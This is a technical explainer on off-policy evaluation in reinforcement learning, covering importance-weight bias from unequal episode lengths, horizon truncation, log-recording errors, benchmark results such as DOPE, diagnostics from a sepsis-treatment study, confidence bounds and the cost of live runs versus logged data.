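Many agents take longer over some decisions than others. Suppose a language agent needs two seconds for its first step and 0.01 seconds more for each further step, because its history keeps growing. It completes 672 steps in an hour, compared with 1,800 if every step took two seconds. The analyst then has to time the target agent on the logged observations and add up the seconds for each episode. If decision times also depend on the situation, the state used in FQE has to include the elapsed time.

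All this assumes that the environment pauses while the agent decides. If doors open and close on a timer, the slow agent would find them in different positions. The same action would then have different consequences for the two agents, and changing the cut-off could not correct for that.

### Why weights favour short episodes

Unequal lengths also distort importance weights. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* that every additional ratio lowers the expected logarithm of the weight. Longer episodes therefore typically have smaller weights, although the average stays at 1. In the maze, the longest episodes are the time-outs, so their weights tend to be the smallest.

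Suppose a log contains 3,000 successes of 200 steps and 7,000 time-outs of 1,000 steps. The behaviour policy picked actions A and B equally often, the target policy picks A 60% of the time, and the choice has no effect on the outcome, so the true success rate is 30% for both policies. An episode with equal numbers of As and Bs has a weight of 0.017 if it succeeds and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ if it times out. Self-normalised importance sampling will usually estimate a success rate above 90%, because the log is unlikely to contain the rare time-outs with very large weights. Ordinary importance sampling avoids this error, since a time-out with a return of 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

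In tasks where failures end early, as when a walking robot falls over, the self-normalised estimate would be too low instead.

Clipping or discarding extreme weights can worsen the imbalance. If the analyst in this example kept only episodes with weights between 0.1 and 10, about 25% of the successes would remain but only 0.2% of the time-outs. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025), a paper on training language models, analyses this kind of error and lets the range of accepted weights depend on length.

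Another shortcut from language-model training is to weight each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes this as standard practice because it makes training more stable. It isn't suitable for evaluation because it adds up one weighted copy of the return for every token, so even if the two policies are identical, it multiplies each return by the length of its sequence.

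### How importance sampling can pick the worse policy

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. Selecting with an unbiased estimator can still be unfair. In the paper's simplest example, the behaviour policy picks an action worth 0.1 nine times in ten and an action worth 1 otherwise, while the alternative policy always picks the action worth 1. With a single logged decision, importance sampling favours the behaviour policy 90% of the time, because the alternative's estimate is 0 whenever the logged action is the one worth 0.1.

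In the paper's example with unequal lengths, each episode starts at random in a chain of either 2 or 80 steps. Action X gives a reward of 1 per step in the short chain, and action Y gives a reward of 1 per step in the long one. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The table shows the median estimate from 100 simulations for two policies, one that picks X 99% of the time and one that picks Y 99% of the time.

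| Policy | Live test | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Mostly Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The policy that mostly picks Y is about 28 times better, but both estimators rank it far below the other policy. A logged 80-step episode with 40 of each action has an importance weight of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so the estimates reflect only the short chain. Neither policy affects how long the episodes last.

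Importance sampling can also be unfair when all episodes have the same length. In another example, every episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent can either collect a reward of 1 at each step or walk to the end of a ten-state chain, where each step earns 10. The short-sighted and far-sighted policies differ equally from the behaviour policy. With 1,000 logged episodes, ordinary importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. In few of the logged episodes did the agent reach the end of the chain and stay there.

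To reduce the effect of length, Doroudi and colleagues group the episodes by length, apply weighted importance sampling within each group, and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the log. In tests with chains of different lengths, this always agreed with the live comparison. The method works less well if the policy affects the length, because the target policy's shares are then unknown. For that case, they suggest a rough substitute based on w^(1/T), where T is the episode's length. In a task where one action led to episodes five times as long, the substitute usually picked the right policy but was unfair at one of the reward settings tested. Its group weights don't add up to 1, so its result isn't an estimate of the target policy's value.

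Shen and colleagues object that small groups make the weighted estimates badly biased. Much like Bossens and Thomas's method, theirs drops ratios by state, and it is unbiased if the action doesn't affect the expected return in those states. Grouping has a more basic problem in the maze, where nearly all the 1,000-step episodes are failures and all the shorter ones are successes. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on each group's share of episodes, which is unknown.

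### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Cutting every episode off after h steps lowers the variance of the estimate but biases it by leaving out later rewards. With a discount factor γ < 1, the bias is at most γʰ r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward.

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the target policy picks action A 55% of the time while the behaviour policy picks it 50% of the time. Without a time limit, the target policy's true value is 100. The table shows the error of ordinary importance sampling with 10,000 logged episodes, each cut off after h steps.

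| Steps kept (h) | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −36.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 |
| 200 | −13.4 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| 300 | −4.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 400 | −1.8 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 500 | −0.7 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 145 | 145 |

Cutting the episodes at 300 steps reduces the error from 145 to 6.4. The best length depends on the size of the log, since more episodes reduce the standard error but not the bias. In the maze, where γ is 1, the bound is infinite, and a shorter horizon measures success within a shorter limit.

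A shorter horizon can also reverse the order of two policies. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at each step but leads to a large penalty after the horizon. With ten steps and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy scores 10 on the shortened task and −90 on the full one, while a patient policy scores 0 on both. More data would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the ranking is correct when the policies' values on the shortened task differ by more than the bound. If rewards can also be negative, the values must differ by more than twice the bound.

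When collecting new data, evaluators can shorten only some of the episodes. Poiani and colleagues do this for discounted tasks, because early rewards count for more. Their estimator stays unbiased as long as at least one episode runs to full length. According to *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024), a schedule fixed in advance may not suit the task, and for some tasks any shortening makes the estimate worse.

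### Errors to look for in the log

Many of these corrections fail if the log doesn't accurately record how or when episodes ended. The table lists errors to check for before choosing an estimator.

| Error | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One flag for every kind of ending | Successes, failures and time-outs look alike | See how many episodes end exactly at the limit |
| Deleted time-outs | The success rate is too high | Compare the number of runs started with the number logged |
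| Mixed limits | The pooled success rate fits no single limit | Look for several peaks in the lengths of unsuccessful episodes |
| Automatic restarts | The next episode's first state appears as the state after a time-out | Look for impossible jumps between states |
| No timestamps | Clock-time limits can't be applied to another agent | Look for separate decision and environment times |

A merged flag is easier to repair when episodes are limited by steps than when they are limited by clock time. An episode of fewer than 1,000 steps can't have reached a 1,000-step limit, but an episode that reached a one-hour limit can have almost any number of steps. Fitting Kubota and colleagues' model of when observation stops also requires a separate flag for time-outs.

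Deleting time-outs also distorts methods that learn from single steps, such as FQE. If a fork is equally likely to lead to the exit or into an endless loop, deleting the time-outs removes every loop from the log, and FQE estimates the fork's value as 1 instead of 0.5. If a known share of the time-outs was deleted at random, the analyst can correct for this by giving the remaining ones more weight. Deleting half of them raises the success rate in the maze log from 30% to 46%, and counting each remaining time-out twice brings it back to 30%.

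Training an agent on the log is not a reliable test for such errors. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in many standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and agents trained on them often still performed well. The algorithms avoid situations missing from the log, and episode length was often a sign of which behaviour was good. In one small example, episodes ended early when the agent touched lava, while the longest ones reached the goal. An off-policy estimate would lack this protection because it adds up the logged rewards whether or not they are right.

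## How close have estimates come to live results, and what are the signs of a bad one?

Researchers can check an off-policy estimate only by running the policy, so most comparisons use simulated tasks, where policies are easy to run. The best estimators have ranked policies well when the log covered what those policies do, but have often done little better than chance when it didn't. An analyst who can't run the policy has to look for warning signs in the log and the estimates, and an estimate can be bad even when there are none.

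### The DOPE benchmark

Fu and colleagues published the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE) benchmark in 2021. Each task has at least one log and between 10 and 96 target policies. Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes in the simulated environment to find its true value.

The tasks form two groups. The first has nine control tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. Its logs come from agents in training and contain both successes and failures. The target policies learned from these logs, so the logs tend to cover what they do. The second group has simulated walking robots, robot hands and mazes, with logs from random behaviour, human operators and trained agents. Its target policies mostly learned by acting in the environment instead, so the logs may lack much of what they do.

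Fu and colleagues summarise the difference as a rank correlation of 0.69 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. The table shows each method's median where the appendix gives one.

| Method | Good coverage | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator, autoregressive | 0.90 | – |
| FQE, squared-error version | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| FQE, distributional version | 0.69 | – |
| Learned simulator, feed-forward | 0.64 | – |
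| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Variational power method (visitation ratios) | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| BestDICE (visitation ratios) | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.23 |

No method was best on every task. The autoregressive simulator, which predicts the next state one variable at a time, had a correlation of 0.98 for a walking robot but −0.33 for a robot arm inserting a ball, where both versions of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) scored above 0.6. Importance sampling had the lowest median in the first group but the highest correlation for the running humanoid, at 0.91. The simulator gave nearly the same value to every policy when it did badly, while the distributional version of FQE greatly overestimated the poor policies when it did badly.

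Besides relying on estimated action probabilities, the reweighting methods were at a disadvantage with deterministic policies. Such a policy gives almost any logged continuous action a probability of zero, so Fu and colleagues added a little random noise to these policies before computing the weights.

The hardest tasks were mazes in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. No method had a good absolute error, and only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero. In one of the largest mazes, FQE chose the worst policy, with a regret@1 of 1.00 on a scale where 0 means choosing the best policy and 1 the worst. In a medium-sized maze, it chose almost the best policy, with a regret@1 of 0.05.

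### Rankings from random logs

DOPE includes logs from a random policy for four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d). Each robot has 11 target policies, saved at different stages of training. For each robot, the table compares rank correlations on the random log with the average across its other logs, which come from partly or fully trained agents.

| Robot | FQE, random log | FQE, other logs | Importance sampling, random log | Importance sampling, other logs |
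|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Ant | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Hopper | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On average, neither method could rank policies from random logs. A walking robot that acts at random probably falls or flails in place, so its log shows little of what a trained robot does. But the other logs were not reliably better. Ranking 11 policies at random gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.32, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was on HalfCheetah, where FQE's correlation was 0.78 with an expert's log and −0.11 with the random one.

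FQE's absolute error was no worse with random logs. For HalfCheetah it was 938, compared with 1,003 to 1,211 for the other logs, and for Hopper it was also slightly lower. An estimator can have a moderate error by giving every policy roughly the average value, but such estimates don't help anyone choose between policies.

### Which conditions favour which estimator

The earlier *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) varied the conditions one at a time. It compared 33 methods in eight environments, with episodes of 2 to 1,000 steps, and used 10,000 live episodes to find each true value. Unlike DOPE, it assumed that the logs covered every action the target policy might take.

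No method was a clear winner here either. MAGIC, which blends reweighting with learned values, did best when it used FQE for the values, but even then it came within 10% of the lowest error in only 30.0% of conditions. FQE alone did so in 23.7%, the visitation-ratio method from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* in 19.0%, and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%.

Four conditions mattered most:

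| Condition | What did better |
|---|---|
| Long episodes | Visitation ratios did much better than importance sampling, given simple states |
| Very different policies, little data | Learned values did better than importance sampling or doubly robust estimates |
| Random environment | Learned values usually did better than doubly robust estimates until the log was large |
| Important information missing from the state | Doubly robust and blended estimates did much better than learned values alone |

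The results for random environments and for missing information agree with the theory described earlier.

Voloshin and colleagues compared how episode length and policy mismatch affect the error. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they either lengthened the episodes or moved the policies apart, keeping the largest possible importance weight the same in both cases. Longer episodes made the error about 10 times as large, while greater mismatch made it about 100 times as large.

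The A-or-B example suggests one reason. If the behaviour policy picks A half the time and the target picks it 90% of the time, the largest weight after 10 steps is 1.8¹⁰, or 357. A target that picks A 67% of the time reaches the same largest weight after 20 steps. But the expected squared weight is 141 in the first case and only about 9 in the second. Many small mismatches therefore make the weights vary less than fewer large ones that produce the same largest weight.

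Every method performed poorly on Enduro, a car-racing video game with image states and episodes of 1,000 steps. None of the methods based on learned values or visitation ratios convincingly beat the average logged return, which ignores the target policy.

Learned simulators were often among the worst methods that Voloshin and colleagues tested, especially with images. Two years later, the autoregressive simulator in DOPE had the best median result, though on tasks with numerical states and good data coverage. An estimator's design can matter as much as its family.

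### Ranking grasping policies by classification

Robot grasping is simpler to evaluate because each attempt either succeeds or fails. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a policy's learned values can distinguish actions that leave success possible from actions that rule it out. The method uses neither importance weights nor a simulator.

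If the environment is deterministic, every action in a successful episode must have left success possible. Actions in a failed episode can't be labeled so easily, because one mistake near the end may have spoiled a good attempt. The method therefore compares the average value that a policy's Q function gives to actions in successful episodes with the average it gives to all logged actions. A larger gap suggests a better policy.

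The link to performance comes from a simple bound. Suppose that success is possible at the start and that, at each of T steps, the policy has an average probability ε of making a fatal mistake while success is still possible. Its success rate is then at least

1 − Tε

For 200 steps and ε = 0.001, this gives 80%, close to the 82% in the earlier table on fatal mistakes. With ε = 0.01 the bound is negative, so it provides no information.

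Irpan and colleagues found that the score predicted the relative performance of image-based grasping policies, including policies trained in simulation and then run on a real robot. But the score ranks policies without estimating their success rates. It also assumes that the agent is rewarded only for success, that the environment is almost deterministic, and that policies choose the action with the highest Q value. An LLM agent usually has no Q function to score. The method would also be of little use in a maze where the agent can undo its mistakes, since almost every move leaves success possible.

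### Newer results on the benchmark tasks

More recent work has concentrated on learned simulators. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, use a diffusion model. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the logged episodes into short pieces of w steps.
2. Train the model to generate a piece of w steps from any starting state.
3. While it generates a piece, steer it towards actions that the target policy favours and away from actions that only the behaviour policy favours.
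4. Start the next piece from the last state of the previous one, and repeat until the episode is complete.
5. Predict the rewards with a separate network, and average the returns.

A model trained on whole episodes has trouble combining parts of different episodes, while a simulator that predicts one step at a time bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so errors can build up. Generating an episode in short pieces is a compromise between the two. With 20-step pieces, the model has to continue from its own output 49 times in a 1,000-step episode, instead of 999 times with single steps.

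The simulator for language agents discussed earlier, ADWM, steers towards the target policy but does not divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities. Goli and colleagues show that this omission can keep the generated episodes too close to the log. In their method, the generated episodes follow the distribution

P_b(τ) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)^α / b(aₜ | sₜ)^λ

up to a constant. With α = λ = 1 this is exactly the target policy's distribution. But full correction can push the model so far from the log that it generates impossible movements, so they typically choose λ below α. This leaves some bias. If the behaviour policy picks A 80% of the time, the target picks it 20% of the time, α is 1 and λ is 0.5, the formula gives A a probability of 33%.

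Goli and colleagues report that their method substantially improves on other recent estimators in squared error, rank correlation and regret, on tasks from the same families as DOPE's harder group. They describe it as the first robust off-policy evaluation method for long tasks with many state variables. It needs gradients of the policy's action probabilities, so it suits robots with continuous movements better than agents that choose between words or buttons.

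### Warning signs in a study of sepsis treatment

Many medical policies cannot be tested live. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used hospital records to evaluate a policy called R-LLMC. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes one of 25 combinations of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The model is sampled eight times, and a separate learned value function picks one of the proposals.

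The evaluation used 500 patients whose records were not used in training. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not, discounted by 0.99 per decision, so every true value lies between −1 and 1. The main estimate is doubly robust with self-normalised weights, and the second uses fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | Effective sample size (of 500) | Largest patient's share of the weight |
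|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (fitted model) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0.2% |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 67% |
| Language model without training on the records | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 | 63% |
| Values learned without a language model | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 99% |

R-LLMC appears to beat the clinicians by 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues publish these diagnostics and warn that the weights limit what the estimates can show.

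The effective sample size for R-LLMC is 1.9. If importance weighting were the only source of information, the earlier rule of thumb would give a standard error of about 0.5, more than twice the apparent gain. The clinicians get a perfect 500 because the calculation compares the fitted clinician model with itself, which makes every ratio 1, so the 500 is not evidence of quality.

The reason is that R-LLMC often disagrees with the clinicians. Pei and colleagues limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. The average ratio should be 1, so at most 5% can exceed 20. So in at least 42% of decisions, R-LLMC gave the clinicians' choice less than a twentieth of the probability that the fitted clinician model gave it. If such disagreements were independent and every stay had the average length of 9.6 decisions, only about three of the 500 patients would have none.

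Even a policy that imitates clinicians can have this problem. Pei and colleagues trained a second network to copy the clinicians' choices. Its effective sample size was 2.46, and its doubly robust estimate was −0.481, far below the clinicians' 0.667. The copy's choices were somewhat more predictable than the clinicians', but it is hard to believe that this would cause so many more deaths. FQE gave the two almost equal estimates, 0.583 and 0.567.

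A single dominant weight is a related sign. One patient accounts for two thirds of R-LLMC's final weight, and only three of the 500 patients have more than ten times the average weight. An analyst can recalculate the estimate without the patient who has the largest weight. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends on how that one patient happened to fare.

Estimates outside the possible range are certainly wrong. Two examples are the −1.498 for random doses and the 1.022 for a version of R-LLMC without its filter for uncertain values. The filter brought the second estimate down to 0.881, but an estimate within the range can be just as unreliable. When Pei and colleagues added the same filter to the network that imitates clinicians, the effective sample size fell from 1.93 to 1.46. Cropping estimates to the possible range would remove the warning sign without fixing the cause of the error.

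A stricter test is to convert the estimate into a survival rate. Of the 500 patients, 424 survived. If the average length of stay did not change, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 98% survived instead of 85%. The top of R-LLMC's interval, 0.968, would require more than 100% to survive. Pei and colleagues do not claim any change in mortality, but the calculation shows how large an improvement the estimate implies.

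Disagreement between estimators is another sign of a bad estimate. For the policy that learned values without a language model, FQE gives a higher value than it gives for the clinicians, while the doubly robust estimator gives a much lower value than it gives for them. At least one estimator must have the order wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### Checks that a bad estimate can pass

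A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose a target policy takes a shortcut in half its episodes and always fails when it does. Otherwise it behaves like the behaviour policy and always succeeds. The behaviour policy takes the shortcut once in 10,000 episodes, so a log of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no shortcuts.

All the logged weights are then equal, at about 0.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000. Self-normalised importance sampling estimates a success rate of 100%, but the true rate is 50%. The error is visible in the average weight, which should be 1 but is only about 0.5 because half of what the target policy does is missing from the log. Self-normalisation divides the average weight out, so the analyst has to check it before normalising.

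FQE has no importance weights to inspect, so the main test is to vary its network, loss, number of rounds and random seed. If the order of the policies changes, it is not a reliable basis for choosing one. On DOPE's running humanoid, two versions of FQE given the same log and policies had rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.74. Across the nine tasks with good coverage, the two versions had nearly the same median correlation, but one had a median absolute error of 27.9 and the other 12.7.

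Settings matter, but the right ones are hard to choose. Voloshin and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation lacks a proper validation signal, such as a score from playing the game, and they recommend simple methods when in doubt. Regression error on held-out episodes is a poor substitute for that signal because it measures accuracy only for actions in the logs.

A more useful check is to estimate the behaviour policy's value, because the log already contains that policy's actual outcomes. The sepsis patients' average outcome is 0.696 before discounting and roughly 0.64 after. FQE estimates 0.567 for the clinicians, which is about 0.07 too low. It estimates that R-LLMC improves on the clinicians by 0.118, which isn't much larger than this error. The errors in the two policies' estimates might cancel in a comparison, but nothing in the log guarantees it. Passing the check would also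 be only weak evidence that an estimator is accurate for a policy that acts differently.

### When estimators agree for the wrong reason

Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the doubly robust estimate and FQE as more informative than either alone, because the two can fail in different ways. But they also note that both use the same FQE predictions. If the log contains little information about the target policy, the doubly robust correction is either mostly noise or close to zero.

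The earlier fork, where the logged agent always turned west, is the extreme case. If the new agent always turns east, an ordinary doubly robust estimator makes no correction for anything after the fork. Its estimate can therefore match FQE's exactly, even though neither method has data on turning east.

Estimators with no shared parts can still be misled by the same flaw in the data. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a severe form of an illness, but the records don't show which patients. Severe cases survive 60% of the time and mild ones 95%, whichever dose they get. Doctors give a high dose to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The low-dose group is therefore mostly mild cases, and 88% of the group survives.

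The policy being evaluated always gives the low dose, so its true survival rate is 77.5%. The table shows what each method would estimate from a large log.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Half the patients have weight 2, and 88% of them survive | 88% |
| FQE | Average outcome after a low dose | 88% |
| Learned simulator | Draws survival after a low dose with its logged frequency | 88% |
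| Doubly robust | FQE's 88%, with an average correction of zero | 88% |

All four methods are wrong by 10.5 points, and a larger log would make them agree more closely.

Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, base their conclusion on agreement among four evaluation methods. They trained policies to choose ventilator settings and found that removing repeated text from clinical notes improved the policies' estimated values under simulated episodes, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. All four methods used records from the same intensive-care database, and the two with importance weights also relied on a fitted model of the clinicians' choices.

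The notes may reduce the problem of missing information, since they record some of what the clinicians knew. However, the four methods also share a reward. Weng and colleagues add points when low blood oxygen rises and subtract points for high air volumes and high oxygen concentrations. A policy can therefore score higher by avoiding those settings, even if patients do no better. Agreement between the methods makes a coding error or an accident of one estimator less likely, but it can't validate the reward or the records.

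### Confidence intervals and guaranteed bounds

Thomas and colleagues developed guaranteed bounds for importance sampling in the 2015 paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. The simplest bound of this type is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements all lie between 0 and M, then with 95% confidence their true mean is at least

average − M · √(ln 20 / 2n)

For a live test scored as success or failure, M is 1, and the bound is 0.05 below the average after about 600 episodes. For ordinary importance sampling, M is the largest possible weight. The table uses the A-or-B example again.

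| Target's probability of A | Steps | Largest weight | Margin with 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 4,000 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 117 | 1.4 | 8.3 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 357 | 4.4 | 76 million |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.8 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

A success rate can't be below 0, so a margin above 1 is uninformative. Clipping helps because, when returns are never negative, it can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Thomas and colleagues build on this idea with an inequality suited to cases with a few very large weights.

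Suppose every return is 1 and the target picks A 90% of the time in 10-step episodes. With 10,000 logged episodes and a ceiling of 10, the clipped estimate averages 0.37 and the Hoeffding lower bound is about 0.25. A lower bound that also uses the observed variance would reach about 0.54 with a ceiling of 40. Both bounds are correct, but neither is close to the true value of 1. With 50-step episodes, any such bound would almost certainly be close to 0.

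Gaps in coverage invalidate upper bounds but not these lower bounds, because when returns are never negative, missing actions can only make ordinary importance sampling estimates too low. In the earlier example from Douglas and colleagues, an upper bound computed from the log without the better action could easily fall below the true value of 0.82. Both kinds of bound also require correct action probabilities, so they lose their guarantee when the analyst has to estimate those probabilities.

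Most studies report a bootstrap interval instead. The analyst draws episodes from the log at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many episodes as the log, then calculates an estimate from it. After repeating this several hundred times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. These intervals are usually much narrower than guaranteed bounds, but they assume that the log is representative in every way that matters.

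A resample can't contain an episode that the log lacks. In the shortcut example, every resample gives a success rate of 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width and misses the true rate by 50 points. FQE has the same problem at the fork. Refitting it to different resamples shows how much its estimate for turning east varies, but if the network extrapolates the same way each time, the estimates will be consistently wrong.

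The sepsis intervals leave out other sources of uncertainty besides coverage. Pei and colleagues kept the fitted models fixed, so the intervals don't include variation from retraining. They also resampled survivors and deaths separately, so every resample contains exactly 76 deaths. The clinicians' interval is therefore only about ±0.02, whereas chance variation in the number of deaths alone would make it about ±0.06. For R-LLMC, one patient has two thirds of the weight. About 37% of resamples leave that patient out, but the estimate then depends on the few other patients with large weights. If most of them survived, the interval will be narrow even though it depends on only a handful of people.

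Pei and colleagues also tested R-LLMC on 571 patients at another hospital, under stricter conditions. They mixed each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until no ratio exceeded 20. On validation patients, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the group, with a minimum of ten, and no patient could have more than about a tenth of the weight. The estimated gain over the clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Part of the drop from 0.214 is expected, because the mixed policy is closer to what the clinicians already do. The stricter conditions made the estimate more reliable, but it applies to the mixed policy rather than to R-LLMC itself.

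## When are live runs the better use of the budget?

A small number of live runs can give a more accurate estimate than a large log. Suppose an off-policy estimate of the maze agent's success rate has no variance but a bias of 0.10, so its mean squared error is 0.01. A live test of n episodes has a mean squared error of 0.21/n, so it matches the off-policy estimate after 21 episodes, which take about nine hours.

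| Bias of the offline estimate | Live episodes with the same mean squared error | Time at two seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 2 hours |
| 0.10 | 21 | 9 hours |
| 0.05 | 84 | 35 hours |
| 0.02 | 525 | 9 days |
| 0.01 | 2,100 | 37 days |

Errors as large as those at the top of this table are common. The touch-predicting robot simulator of Huang and colleagues was off by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 14 live maze episodes would give an error of that size. Unlike an offline estimate's error bar, a live test's also accounts for all of its error.

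Live runs become less practical as the number of candidates grows. Running 50 maze agents live for 21 episodes each would take about 18 days, but a single log can be enough to evaluate all 50 if it covers the actions they would take.

Collecting new logs costs money, while existing ones are free to reuse. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, consider a buyer who can purchase records from several existing policies at different prices. Under their rule, the buyer finds the target policy with the least certain estimate, then buys the next record from the existing policy that reduces that uncertainty most per unit of cost. The rule doesn't depend on a fixed total budget, so the data remain useful if the budget is cut.

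Suppose the situation is always the same and the target policy always takes action A. Records from one source cost 1 each, and 10% of them show A. Records from another source cost 5 each, and 60% of them show A. The more expensive source is the better buy because it supplies 0.12 records of A per unit of money, compared with 0.10 from the cheaper one.

Biswas and Zhu cover only one-step decisions, but the same arithmetic shows why live runs are the better use of the budget for long episodes. A live run always matches the target policy. A random choice among four moves matches a deterministic target policy a quarter of the time, so one-step random records are worth buying for importance sampling if they cost less than a quarter as much as live runs. In a ten-step episode, all ten moves must match, so random episodes would have to cost less than a millionth as much as live ones.

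### What each method requires from the agent

Off-policy evaluation avoids running the agent in the real environment, but it still needs the agent's decisions or their probabilities. The table assumes a log of 525 maze episodes with 399,000 steps, the same size as the nine-day live test.

| Method | What the agent has to supply | Number | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | A decision at every step | 399,000 | Separate episodes, given copies of the maze |
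| Importance sampling | The probability of every logged action | Up to 399,000 | Everything |
| FQE | A choice in every logged next state | Up to 399,000 | Everything |
| Learned simulator, 525 episodes | A decision at every simulated step | About 399,000 | Separate episodes |

Some of these numbers can be much smaller. FQE needs only 400 choices from a memoryless agent. If the agent is deterministic, importance sampling can stop checking a logged episode at the first move that differs from the agent's choice. In a log from a random policy with four possible moves at each step, that takes 1.33 checks per episode on average, or about 700 for the whole log.

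A simulator saves little time if the agent is the slow part. Suppose each two-second step consists of 1.9 seconds for the agent and 0.1 for the maze. Even an instantaneous simulator would only shorten the test from 9.2 days to 8.8. If the maze took 1.9 seconds and the agent 0.1, the same simulator would cut the test to 11 hours. When the agent is slow and the environment is easy to copy, running many live copies in parallel is just as fast as using a simulator and has no model error.

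Some agents return an action without its probability. This rules out exact importance weights, doubly robust estimates, and most of the live-sampling methods below. FQE can use sampled actions instead, and simulators and live tests don't need the probabilities. A deterministic agent doesn't have this problem, because its chosen action has a probability of 1.

If a random agent has only a few possible actions, the analyst can query it repeatedly in each logged state and estimate the logged action's probability from the share of answers that match it. If the answers are independent, ordinary importance sampling remains unbiased, but its variance rises. In the A-or-B example with the 0.9 target, the expected squared weight for ten steps is 141 with known probabilities, 175 with ten queries per step and 1,024 with one query per step. For an agent that writes free text, exact matches would usually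 be too rare for this to work.

### Choosing actions that reduce the variance

When an agent makes random choices, a tester can change how often each choice occurs in the live runs and correct for the change with importance weights. Hanna and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment with positive returns, the right behaviour policy gives the target policy's exact value from a single episode. This behaviour policy generates each episode with its probability under the target policy, multiplied by the episode's return and divided by the target policy's value. In a deterministic maze that the target policy solves 30% of the time, the behaviour policy would take only successful routes, and every episode would have a return of 1 and a weight of 0.3. Failures have a return of 0, so leaving them out causes no bias. However, constructing this behaviour policy requires knowing the target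 policy's value, which is what the tester is trying to estimate.

Hanna and colleagues' algorithm searches during the test for a better policy for collecting data. It starts with the target policy, and after each batch it makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the square of the episode's weighted return. After the search, they collected 100 more episodes on a four-by-four grid. For a partly trained target policy, the mean squared error was 85% lower than with 100 ordinary live episodes, and for a fully trained one, whose returns varied less, it was 31% lower.

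Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, learn the behaviour policy from an existing log before the live test starts. It picks actions in proportion to

π(a | s) · √M(s, a)

where M(s, a) is the expected squared return if the agent takes action a and then follows the target policy. This is the best choice for one step if the later steps follow the target policy. To learn M, split the return G into the next reward r and the remainder G′, with γ = 1:

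G² = r² + 2rG′ + G′²

The expected value of G′ is Q(s, a) − r, so the first two terms average 2rQ(s, a) − r². FQE can therefore learn Q from the logged rewards, then run again with 2rQ(s, a) − r² as the reward to learn M.

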